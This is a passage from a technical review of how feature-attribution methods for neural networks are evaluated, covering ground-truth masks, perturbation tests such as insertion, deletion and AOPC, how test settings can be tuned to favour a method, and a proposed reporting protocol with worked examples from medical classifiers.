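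The mask can also mark steps that contain hardly any usable signal. A pulse of amplitude 2 with a 60-step window rises above one standard deviation of the noise for only 23 steps, and a pulse of amplitude 1 never does. Yet in both classes, the mask marks all 60 steps as ones an attribution should highlight. The higher location scores for class 1 may therefore reflect a feature that stands out better from the noise rather than a better explanation of the network's decision.

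Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab*, with a deliberately tiny example, that a trained network may ignore part of a designed feature. They trained a network on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When shown the objects separately, it was right every time with the edge objects but only half the time with the central ones. Scoring an attribution against a mask of both objects would therefore penalise it for correctly leaving out the central one.

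Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, report a similar effect in networks that classify shapes pasted onto textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, Integrated Gradients placed 95% of its attribution for a convolutional network inside the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the share fell to 53%. The network had apparently learned to use the background, and if so, a correct attribution should overlap less with the shape.

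Some features have no location that a mask could mark. *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* reports that attribution methods fail systematically on patterns such as a dominant frequency, which can extend over a whole recording. For example, a network that identifies a heart rhythm by its frequency may depend only slightly on each beat.

A model can also rely on features that contain no information about the class. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial example, twelve such features help a linear model cancel noise. A mask of the informative features would omit these features. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions follow class information or other properties of the data, such as how conspicuous a feature is. They trained networks on images with no watermark, with a translucent watermark that depends on the class, or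 with one that appears regardless of class.

### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues set all of a network's weights by hand so that they would know what it uses. Their main network receives images with four patches of different colours on a very dark grey background. It counts the pixels of each colour and predicts the colour with the most pixels.

The correct attribution follows from this calculation. Background pixels contribute nothing. Every pixel of the predicted colour counts in favour of the prediction, and every pixel of the other three colours counts equally against it, because it raises the score of a competing class.

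The researchers then gave the network a weakness like that of trained networks. They added channels that are inactive for the patch colours and the background but respond to any other colour, and connected them at random to the part that counts pixels. Black (0, 0, 0) looks almost the same to a person as the background (20, 20, 20), but it activates the extra channels. Removing pixels by painting them black therefore produces unpredictable outputs.

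They ranked eight attribution methods by agreement with the correct attribution and again by each of three perturbation tests. The table gives the rank correlation between the agreement ranking and each test's ranking. The ranks printed in the paper's appendix do not reproduce the reported correlations, so the last two columns show correlations recalculated from those ranks.

| Test | Reported, with extra channels | Reported, without | Recalculated, with | Recalculated, without |
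|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | .02 | .42 | -.36 | .76 |
| Deletion | .47 | .61 | -.19 | .67 |
| Sensitivity-N | .65 | .81 | .02 | .43 |

In both versions, all three tests agree better with the truth when the network does not react to unfamiliar colours. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such reactions make perturbation tests unreliable.

However, the comparison changes the truth ranking as well as the network. The first truth ranking counts only the pixels in favour of the prediction, while the second counts all relevant pixels. Deletion puts the eight methods in the same order in both cases, so its higher correlation comes entirely from the change in the truth ranking. With the second truth ranking used for both networks, the correlation rises from .50 to .76 for insertion but only from .40 to .43 for Sensitivity-N. This assumes that the truth ranking would be the same for both networks.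 The appendix is also inconsistent about whether the second network still had the extra channels.

The evidence that unfamiliar colours distort the ranking is therefore fairly good for insertion and weak for the other two tests. One would also expect the largest effect for insertion, since it starts from an entirely black image.

Agreement was almost perfect in a simpler task, where the network counted white pixels on a black background and output the remainder after dividing the count by 30. The rank correlation with the truth was .94 for insertion, .98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N.

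This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to change the tests. Removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder the same, so they compared the outputs before and after each single-pixel step and counted the steps that changed the output. Only white pixels change the output, and the truth mask marks exactly those pixels. The modified tests therefore count how many pixels from the mask each method ranks early, which is close to what the truth ranking measures. The result shows that a perturbation test can work when each feature has its own effect and the replacement is the real background, but trained networks rarely meet these two conditions.

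### Testing the scores on decision trees

A decision tree is another model whose workings anyone can read. It reaches its output by testing one feature after another, following a path set by the yes-or-no answers. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained one tree on images of circles, squares and crosses with black backgrounds, and another on images of the same shapes with textured backgrounds. For each of 2,000 test images per tree, their attribution lists the pixels that the tree tested on its path and weights each pixel by how much the test helped to separate the training data.

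They regard this attribution as perfect, so they expect it to get perfect scores. Two of the scores in the table correlate changes in the output with the attributions of the altered pixels. Region Perturbation is the AOPC. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the attribution and the actual change.

| Score | Value they expect | Black background | Textured background |
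|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | .79 | .30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | .78 | .49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | .22 | .23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four scores is reliable enough for real use. This doesn't follow from their numbers for Region Perturbation. As with Edin and colleagues' small models, the highest possible AOPC may be well below 1, so a value of .22 could be good or bad for these trees. The AOPC also rose slightly on the textured images, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write that all four scores got worse.

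The attribution lists the right pixels, but its weights describe how useful a test in the tree was over the whole training set, not how much a pixel changed the output for one image. A low score could therefore be correct if the scoring method uses the sizes of the attributions. Also, if a pixel the tree checks is already black, painting it black changes nothing, even though the tree used it.

The two correlations fell from .79 to .30 and from .78 to .49. This drop is stronger evidence against the scores, because the researchers derived the attributions in the same way for both trees. They think the correlations fell because removing parts of a textured picture produces more unusual images. They also point out that altered inputs will usually stay in a catch-all class, like the "normal" recordings in the irregular-beat example.

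One can also judge a score by how often it ranks the better of two explanations higher, rather than by whether it reaches a perfect value. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) calls this diagnosticity and applies it to language models. The researchers edit a model so that they know which of two explanations matches its reasoning, then check which one the score ranks higher. A score with no fixed upper limit can still do well on this test. The test would also suit the decision trees, for example with a second attribution that lists pixels the tree never tested.

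### Errors in the attributions

The attributions can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues built small networks with known calculations, each with one property that might make attribution difficult, and compared the results of seven attribution methods with the expected answers. All seven methods were almost exactly right for a simple weighted sum.

The methods did worse when one feature could cancel another. In the researchers' example, a patient's normal temperature usually indicates a low risk but means little after a fever-reducing drug. The mean squared error was .055 for Shapley sampling, .175 for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and .470 for KernelSHAP. In the hand-built network, the cancellation makes the gradients zero, so gradient-based methods attribute nothing to either feature. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling are meant to estimate the same quantity, so the choice of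 the correct answer can't explain the difference between their errors, and at least one of them must estimate that quantity badly.

Another network depends on features whose value is zero, as a diagnosis can depend on a heart rate of zero. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so it gives these features an attribution of zero. Its error was 11.9, while the other six methods had errors of at most 0.004.

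Some errors come from the software. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, should have given no credit to features that raise all class scores equally. With the default settings of Captum, a widely used library, its error was 62.9. The error fell to 0.99 when the researchers explained logits instead of probabilities, and to 0 when they also applied the normalisation that the original method prescribes for logits. Anyone who benchmarked DeepLIFT with the default settings would mistake the library's error for a flaw in the method.

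The researchers mostly obtained the expected answers in these tests by setting features to zero, so the answers depend on that convention. A method that compares the input with a reference other than zero could describe that comparison correctly and still get a large error.

Zhang and colleagues found similar errors with their colour-counting network. DeepSHAP located the relevant pixels well but often gave them the wrong sign. Their test requires a score of at least .5 for agreement with the truth. Integrated Gradients failed with plain black as its reference and passed with the true background colour. LIME, which needs the image divided into segments, passed with two segmentation programs and failed with a third.

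### Interventions on the data itself

Networks with hand-set weights are very unlike the ones people use, and a mask may not fit a trained network. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take a middle course. They construct the data so that they can remove a part cleanly, then measure how much a trained network's output changes. The correct attribution for part $S_j$ of an input $x$ is

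$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the same input without that part. In synthetic images of birds, for example, they can generate the same bird without wings and need no grey patch to cover them. Their framework extends this idea from colour images to black-and-white images, tables and time series. Tests of nine attribution methods showed significant limitations.

The standard describes the trained network rather than the designer's intentions, so it still works when the network has learned a shortcut. But it removes one part of the input at a time, so if two irregular beats are each enough for "abnormal", both get a value of 0. It is also an occlusion score with a better replacement for the removed part, so it will tend to favour occlusion over methods that define contributions differently.

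Baer and colleagues' synthetic series would allow the same kind of test. The researchers generated each series by adding a feature to noise, so they could subtract the feature at any time step and leave the original noise, using the same scaling as for the intact series. If ResNet still favoured class 0, zeros and added noise could not be the reason.

They could also find which parts of the feature each network needs by showing it series with only the edges or only the middle of the window, as Zhang and colleagues did with their two objects. A mask of the parts that change the output would be a fairer standard for the location score. Swapping the background noise between the two classes would show whether ResNet uses differences in the spread of the noise. Without such checks, the disagreement in the ResNet results could come from the attributions, the perturbation test or the mask, and the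 published figures do not show how much each contributes.

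## Choosing settings and reporting results

When the correct attributions are unknown, nobody can prove which test settings are right, so a researcher can try several defensible settings and publish whichever favours a particular method. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) measured how much results can change without any setting looking unusual.

### Searching for a favourable setting

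Let $F(e, a)$ be the score that attribution $e$ gets with settings $a$, where higher is better, and let $A$ be the settings that other researchers would accept. The paper defines two optimisation problems. Intra-manipulation looks for the setting that gives method $m$ its best score:

$$\max_{a \in A} F(e_m, a)$$

Inter-manipulation looks for the setting that makes the method look best next to its rivals:

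$$\max_{a \in A} \Big[ F(e_m, a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}, a) \Big]$$

The researchers tried both on Saliency, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers. They used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 1,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST, 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST and 100 photographs from ImageNet. They removed all of each image in MoRF order and recorded the area under the curve, where lower is better.

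The set $A$ had 18 combinations of step size (three values), replacement (uniform noise, normal noise or blur) and normalisation of the attributions (with or without). Simple rescaling doesn't change the order of the features, so probably only nine were distinct. The standard setting for the three small-image collections was uniform noise with 28 pixels per step.

On MNIST, changing only the replacement was enough to move LRP from last place to first.

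| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

The black background may explain this. Blurring a black pixel among other black pixels leaves it black, while noise turns it into a bright speck. A ranking that puts background pixels near the top can therefore do well with noise and badly with blur. Saliency can rank such pixels highly, whereas LRP often behaves like gradient times input, which scores them zero.

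Intra-manipulation reduced the areas by 66% to 82%, with the area for Saliency on the X-rays falling from 23.28 to 4.23. Much of this reduction probably comes from the units, because the published areas don't seem to be divided by the number of steps. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so removing them takes 28 steps at 28 pixels per step, but only 14 at 56. Doubling the step size would then halve the area even if the curve kept its shape. For Saliency on MNIST, this alone would reduce the area from 20.23 to about 10.1, and the other settings would account for the remaining fall to 6.80.

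Inter-manipulation is the more serious test because it compares methods under the same settings. The table gives the winner before and after each search.

| Images | Standard settings | Tuned for LRP | Tuned for Saliency | Tuned for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
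| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

In eight cases the favoured method did not already rank first, and the search moved it to first in three of them. On the X-rays, any of the three methods could rank first, though Saliency and KernelSHAP each did so by only about 2%. On ImageNet, Saliency stayed first, but the search cut its lead over KernelSHAP from 2.9% to 0.6%.

A determined researcher could probably find settings that favour a chosen method more strongly than these searches did. The objective subtracts raw areas, so a setting can score higher merely because it makes all the areas larger. On FashionMNIST, the published scores are identical for the search that favoured Saliency and the one that favoured KernelSHAP. The 18 combinations also leave out the removal order, the extent and the choice between probabilities and logits.

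### Ranking across all acceptable settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. They run the test with every setting in $A$, rank the $M$ methods from 0 (best) to $M-1$ (worst) each time, and average:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

where $R_m(a)$ is the rank of method $m$ with setting $a$. Averaged over the four collections, they report .29 for LRP, .31 for KernelSHAP and .41 for Saliency, and conclude that Saliency is consistently weaker.

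That conclusion conflicts with their own scores. On FashionMNIST, they give LRP a mean rank of .33 with no spread, which would put it second in all 18 settings. But LRP had the largest area with the standard settings. Saliency has the worst mean rank on FashionMNIST, although it had the smallest area in every comparison they published for that dataset.

A programming error would explain the published values. Sorting functions often return the methods in order of score, which is easy to mistake for the rank of each method. Suppose Saliency came first in every FashionMNIST setting, LRP came last with both kinds of noise, and KernelSHAP came last with blur. If the methods are numbered 0, 1 and 2 in the order of the table, this error produces the published values.

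| Method | Correct mean rank | Result of the slip | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | .56 | .33 ± .00 | .33 ± .00 |
| Saliency | .00 | .44 ± .31 | .44 ± .31 |
| KernelSHAP | .44 | .22 ± .31 | .22 ± .31 |

If this is what happened, Saliency was the best method on FashionMNIST under every setting, and the overall ranking needs recalculating.

Even with correct ranks, the result depends on how the researcher chooses $A$. In the MNIST example above, one noise setting and one blur setting give mean ranks of .17 for Saliency and .33 for LRP, so Saliency leads. If the researcher instead includes three strengths of blur, all with the same ranking, LRP leads with .17 against .25. A researcher who wants LRP to win can therefore add more blur settings without hiding the noise result.

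The choice of which other methods to include can also change which of two methods has the better average rank. Suppose method A beats method B in two settings out of three. Now add two methods that rank between B and A in the third setting and behind both in the others. Counting first place as 0, A's average rank is then (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1 and B's is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = .67, so B moves ahead of A although neither method's scores have changed.

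Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the ranks depend on the methods compared, that choosing $A$ takes expertise, and that a badly chosen $A$ could make manipulation easier. They also recommend showing each data set separately. Ranks also treat a lead of 0.6% the same as one of 20%. The Mean Resilience Rank is therefore a useful summary of a fixed list of settings if the scores for each setting appear next to it.

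### Attributions trained to score well

A researcher can also leave the test settings unchanged and train the attribution method to score well on the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does this openly with Ra-NEM, which attaches a second network to the frozen classifier. The second network ranks the pixels of each training image, keeps a random number of the top ones, and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. Training rewards the second network when the classifier's probability for its original class stays high. Because the number of pixels kept is random, the average of these probabilities estimates the insertion score.

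The table compares Ra-NEM with the best of the other methods on insertion minus deletion. NEMt, an earlier method in the same family, selects a set of important pixels instead of training on a full ranking.

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | .607 | .568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | .468 | .440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | .506 | .456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | .395 | .532 (RISE) |

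Ra-NEM came only fifth on VGG16, so training for the score doesn't guarantee the best score. According to the paper, this is because Ra-NEM predicts the attribution for a new image in one pass and can get it wrong, while most of the other methods work on each image directly. Ra-NEM's lead on ResNet50 is also a little smaller than it looks. Five repeated training runs all scored better than RISE, but their scores of .581 to .602 were below the .607 in the main comparison.

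Ra-NEM's gain does seem to persist when the replacement value changes. The earlier comparison of noise, zero and blur couldn't show this, because Ra-NEM was trained with all three. Another experiment, on ConvNeXt, compared versions trained with one replacement each. The main test uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, so the version trained only with noise had used neither in training. It still scored .465, almost as much as the version trained with all three and more than any competing method. The experiment covers only one network, but the result makes it unlikely that Ra-NEM merely memorised one kind of replacement.

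The other methods were less stable. On ConvNeXt, RISE beat Integrated Gradients whenever insertion and deletion used the same fill, whether noise, zero or blur. In the main test, which used a different fill for each, Integrated Gradients did better, scoring .332 to RISE's .253.

Mixing fills also changes the score of a random ranking, which averages about zero with a single fill. For example, if blurring at random leaves the average output at .50 and zeroing at random leaves it at .30, a random ranking scores .20. The paper reports no score for a random ranking, so readers can't tell how much of the .332 comes from the fills.

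It is harder to say whether a high score still means a correct explanation. For a linear model, the best-scoring order is the correct one for the chosen replacement. With a network, optimizing for the score can also reward a ranking that scores well because the network reacts erratically to altered inputs. This probably happened in Hase and colleagues' direct search for high-scoring words.

There may also be no single correct ranking. Suppose a model outputs .60 when given feature C, with or without one other feature, and .95 when given A and B together. The best single feature is C and the best pair is A and B, but a ranking that puts C first cannot have A and B as its top two. The paper proves that one ranking is best at every set size only if each best set contains the next smaller one, and it acknowledges that this is unrealistic for many models.

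Ra-NEM did well on other tests, too. Its attributions changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the image, and almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights. The second result is weak evidence, because Ra-NEM uses the classifier's internal activations, so its output would probably change in any case. The paper calls this result unsurprising. The paper doesn't test Ra-NEM against known answers, and such a test matters most when a method's training has already used the score.

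### How recent studies report their scores

Training and evaluation can overlap less visibly. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain predictions from intensive-care records by breaking a model's internal activity into recurring patterns. They train a selector to choose patterns that preserve the prediction when kept and change it when dropped, which is close to what their evaluation measures. Their method had the highest AOPC on four of five architectures, including one where it scored .086, compared with .063 for the next-best method and .002 for random scores. On the fifth architecture it scored only .016, while two gradient-based methods scored about .07.

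The study defines three ways to remove a measurement:

- delete it;
- replace it with the median for that variable;
- replace it with the same patient's nearest other measurement of that variable.

Yeo and colleagues use the third for their main results because it produces the most realistic records. But it can leave the evidence in place. If a patient's heart rate is about 130 all day, replacing one reading with the next changes almost nothing, even if the model relies on the high rate. Replacing it with a median of, say, 85 would reveal this. The main table also averages over two hospital databases and three tasks, one of which is predicting death in hospital. About 14% of patients died, so that part of the average mostly reflects survivors.

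Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, are more careful about the replacement. Their classifier divides a recording into segments and describes each one by weights that add up to 1 and measure how closely the segment resembles certain typical patterns. In their first deletion test, they replaced the weights with zeros, a combination that never occurs in real data. They then repeated the test on the same frozen classifier with two valid replacements, equal weights and the average weights from the training data.

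With equal weights, the area under the accuracy curve for recordings of epileptic brain activity was .751 for the researchers' own ranking, .763 for Gradient SHAP and .788 for a random order. Lower is better, so both rankings beat the random order, as they also did with average weights. The researchers claim only that the segments matter to this classifier "under the specified replacement", which is a good example for other studies.

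Results for each class would have helped, though. Four of the five original classes in this data set count as "no seizure". If the five are equally common, a classifier that answered "no seizure" for every altered recording would still be right 80% of the time. All three areas are close to .80, so most of the lost accuracy could come from the seizure recordings.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* also relies on a random control in its tests of 30 product series from a grocery chain. Ranking inputs by attribution beat ranking them at random by an average of .217 on deletion and .271 on insertion. Both gaps were statistically significant in all five repetitions with different reference data. However, the ranking appears to come from SHAP estimates for single inputs, so the result is weaker evidence about the paper's own method, which gives contributions for whole groups such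 as "promotion".

The paper also reports the standard deviations between series, which were .24 for deletion and .44 for insertion. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the attribution did worse than random on about 18% of series for deletion and 27% for insertion. A manager who wants to know why the model forecasts high sales for one product can't assume that the average result applies to it.

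Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) report both the spread of their results and the results for each class in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They classified brain scans by tumour type and compared an ordinary network with one trained to give consistent heatmaps when the image is flipped or cropped. With the extra training, 36% of heatmaps had their highest point inside the tumour, up from 27%.

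The perturbation scores were mixed. Insertion improved from .73 to .78, deletion worsened from .36 to .41, and a third score, based on removing whole regions, stayed at .57. The researchers conclude that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness. Since the scores come from two different networks, the small changes in insertion and deletion may reflect the networks more than the heatmaps.

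The differences between tumour types were much larger than those between networks. These are the scores for the ordinary network.

| Tumour type | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Region removal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | .96 | .69 | .44 |
| Glioma | .81 | .39 | .42 |
| Pituitary | .43 | .07 | .91 |

Meningioma has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score, and pituitary tumours have the reverse. One would expect this if the network tends to classify altered scans as meningioma, whatever the heatmap highlights. Someone who looked only at deletion would think the heatmaps for pituitary tumours were excellent, although only 7% of those heatmaps peaked inside the tumour. Testing a random ranking for each class would show how much of the pattern does not depend on the heatmaps.

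### A checklist for attribution studies

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed ten things that any study using attributions should report. They present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

1. The model, its training and the output to be explained.
2. What counts as a feature, and any smoothing or rescaling of the attribution.
3. The attribution method's reference input.
4. What it means, for that method, for a feature to be absent.
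5. The path or sampling scheme the method uses.
6. The mathematical properties the method does and doesn't guarantee.
7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error.
8. Whether the attribution changes when one randomises the model's weights or the training labels.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. Known weaknesses of the method in this setting.

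This would prevent many misunderstandings about how researchers computed an attribution, but it covers much less of how they tested it. The paper's example of a complete report gives an insertion score of .74 as its faithfulness result, but no replacement value, step size or random ranking for that score, so a reader can't tell whether .74 is good. The example's Integrated Gradients attribution uses a blurred image as its reference, and insertion tests often start from a blurred image too, which could favour the method. The list also doesn't include results by class.

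### A protocol for perturbation tests

The following steps would fill these gaps.

1. Fix the settings before comparing methods. Write down the replacement values, step size, order, extent, output quantity and summary score, and try them out on data that the final test doesn't use. If two methods are equally good and nine settings give unrelated results, each method has a 99.8% chance of winning at least once. Real settings give related results, so the chance is lower, but readers still need to know how many settings the researchers tried.

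2. Use at least three replacement values and report each one. At least one should play no part in the attribution method, either as its reference input or in its training. If the ranking of methods changes, the study should say so, because an average would hide it.

3. Include random and reversed rankings. The random ones separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of removal itself, and should include compact blocks as well as scattered features. The reversed one supplies the LeRF curve for a combined-order score.

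4. Report every class separately, with its curves, sample size and spread. If scores within a class have a standard deviation of .30, the standard error of the class mean is about .017 with 300 recordings and .067 with 20. A rare class may need extra recordings before a difference of .05 means anything. The class-adjusted score can accompany these results but can't replace them.

5. Classify a blank input for each replacement value, to see which class that value favours.

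6. Add a check with known answers. Sarpong and Commey describe one for text classifiers, in which researchers plant artificial words that give away the label, confirm that the trained model uses them, and see whether the attribution ranks them near the top. For heart recordings, one could add a small marker to the abnormal training examples. The researchers know exactly what they added, so they can subtract it again and confirm that the output changes.

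Researchers can also use the planted marker to check the perturbation test itself. They build one ranking that puts the marker first and another that puts it last, and run both through the planned test. If the ranking that puts the marker last scores better, they need a different replacement value. A marker is usually easier to find than a natural feature, so passing this check is a minimum requirement.

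Suppose a hospital follows these steps and gets the following deletion scores for one attribution method. The last column is the probability the classifier assigns to the class when the input is blank.

| Class and replacement | Attribution | Random order | Reversed order | Blank input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, zero | .40 | .70 | .86 | .12 |
| Abnormal, noise | .46 | .68 | .83 | .15 |
| Normal, zero | .88 | .88 | .88 | .88 |
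| Normal, noise | .85 | .85 | .85 | .85 |

For abnormal recordings, the hospital can claim that overwriting the top-ranked steps lowers this classifier's output faster than overwriting random ones, with either replacement. If a second method scored consistently worse on the same recordings, the hospital could also say that the first method ranks the steps better by this measure. For normal recordings, it can only report that the test didn't distinguish between rankings. The hospital needs the spread as well as the mean to say how often the attribution beats a random order on abnormal recordings.

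Perturbation scores are worth keeping in such a study because they test the classifier the hospital uses, on recordings from its own patients, and nobody has to mark the right answer by hand. They can also show that a plausible method does no better than chance, as Samek and colleagues found for gradients when they compared them with random orders.

The other tests have different weaknesses. A tumour outline may leave out what the model relies on, and Akter and colleagues cite evidence that this is possible in their data. Randomising the weights shows whether an attribution depends on the model, but not whether it is right. With planted markers, the correct attribution is known, but the markers may not resemble the features that matter in practice. If an attribution method does well on all of these tests, its success is less likely to be due to a flaw in one of them.
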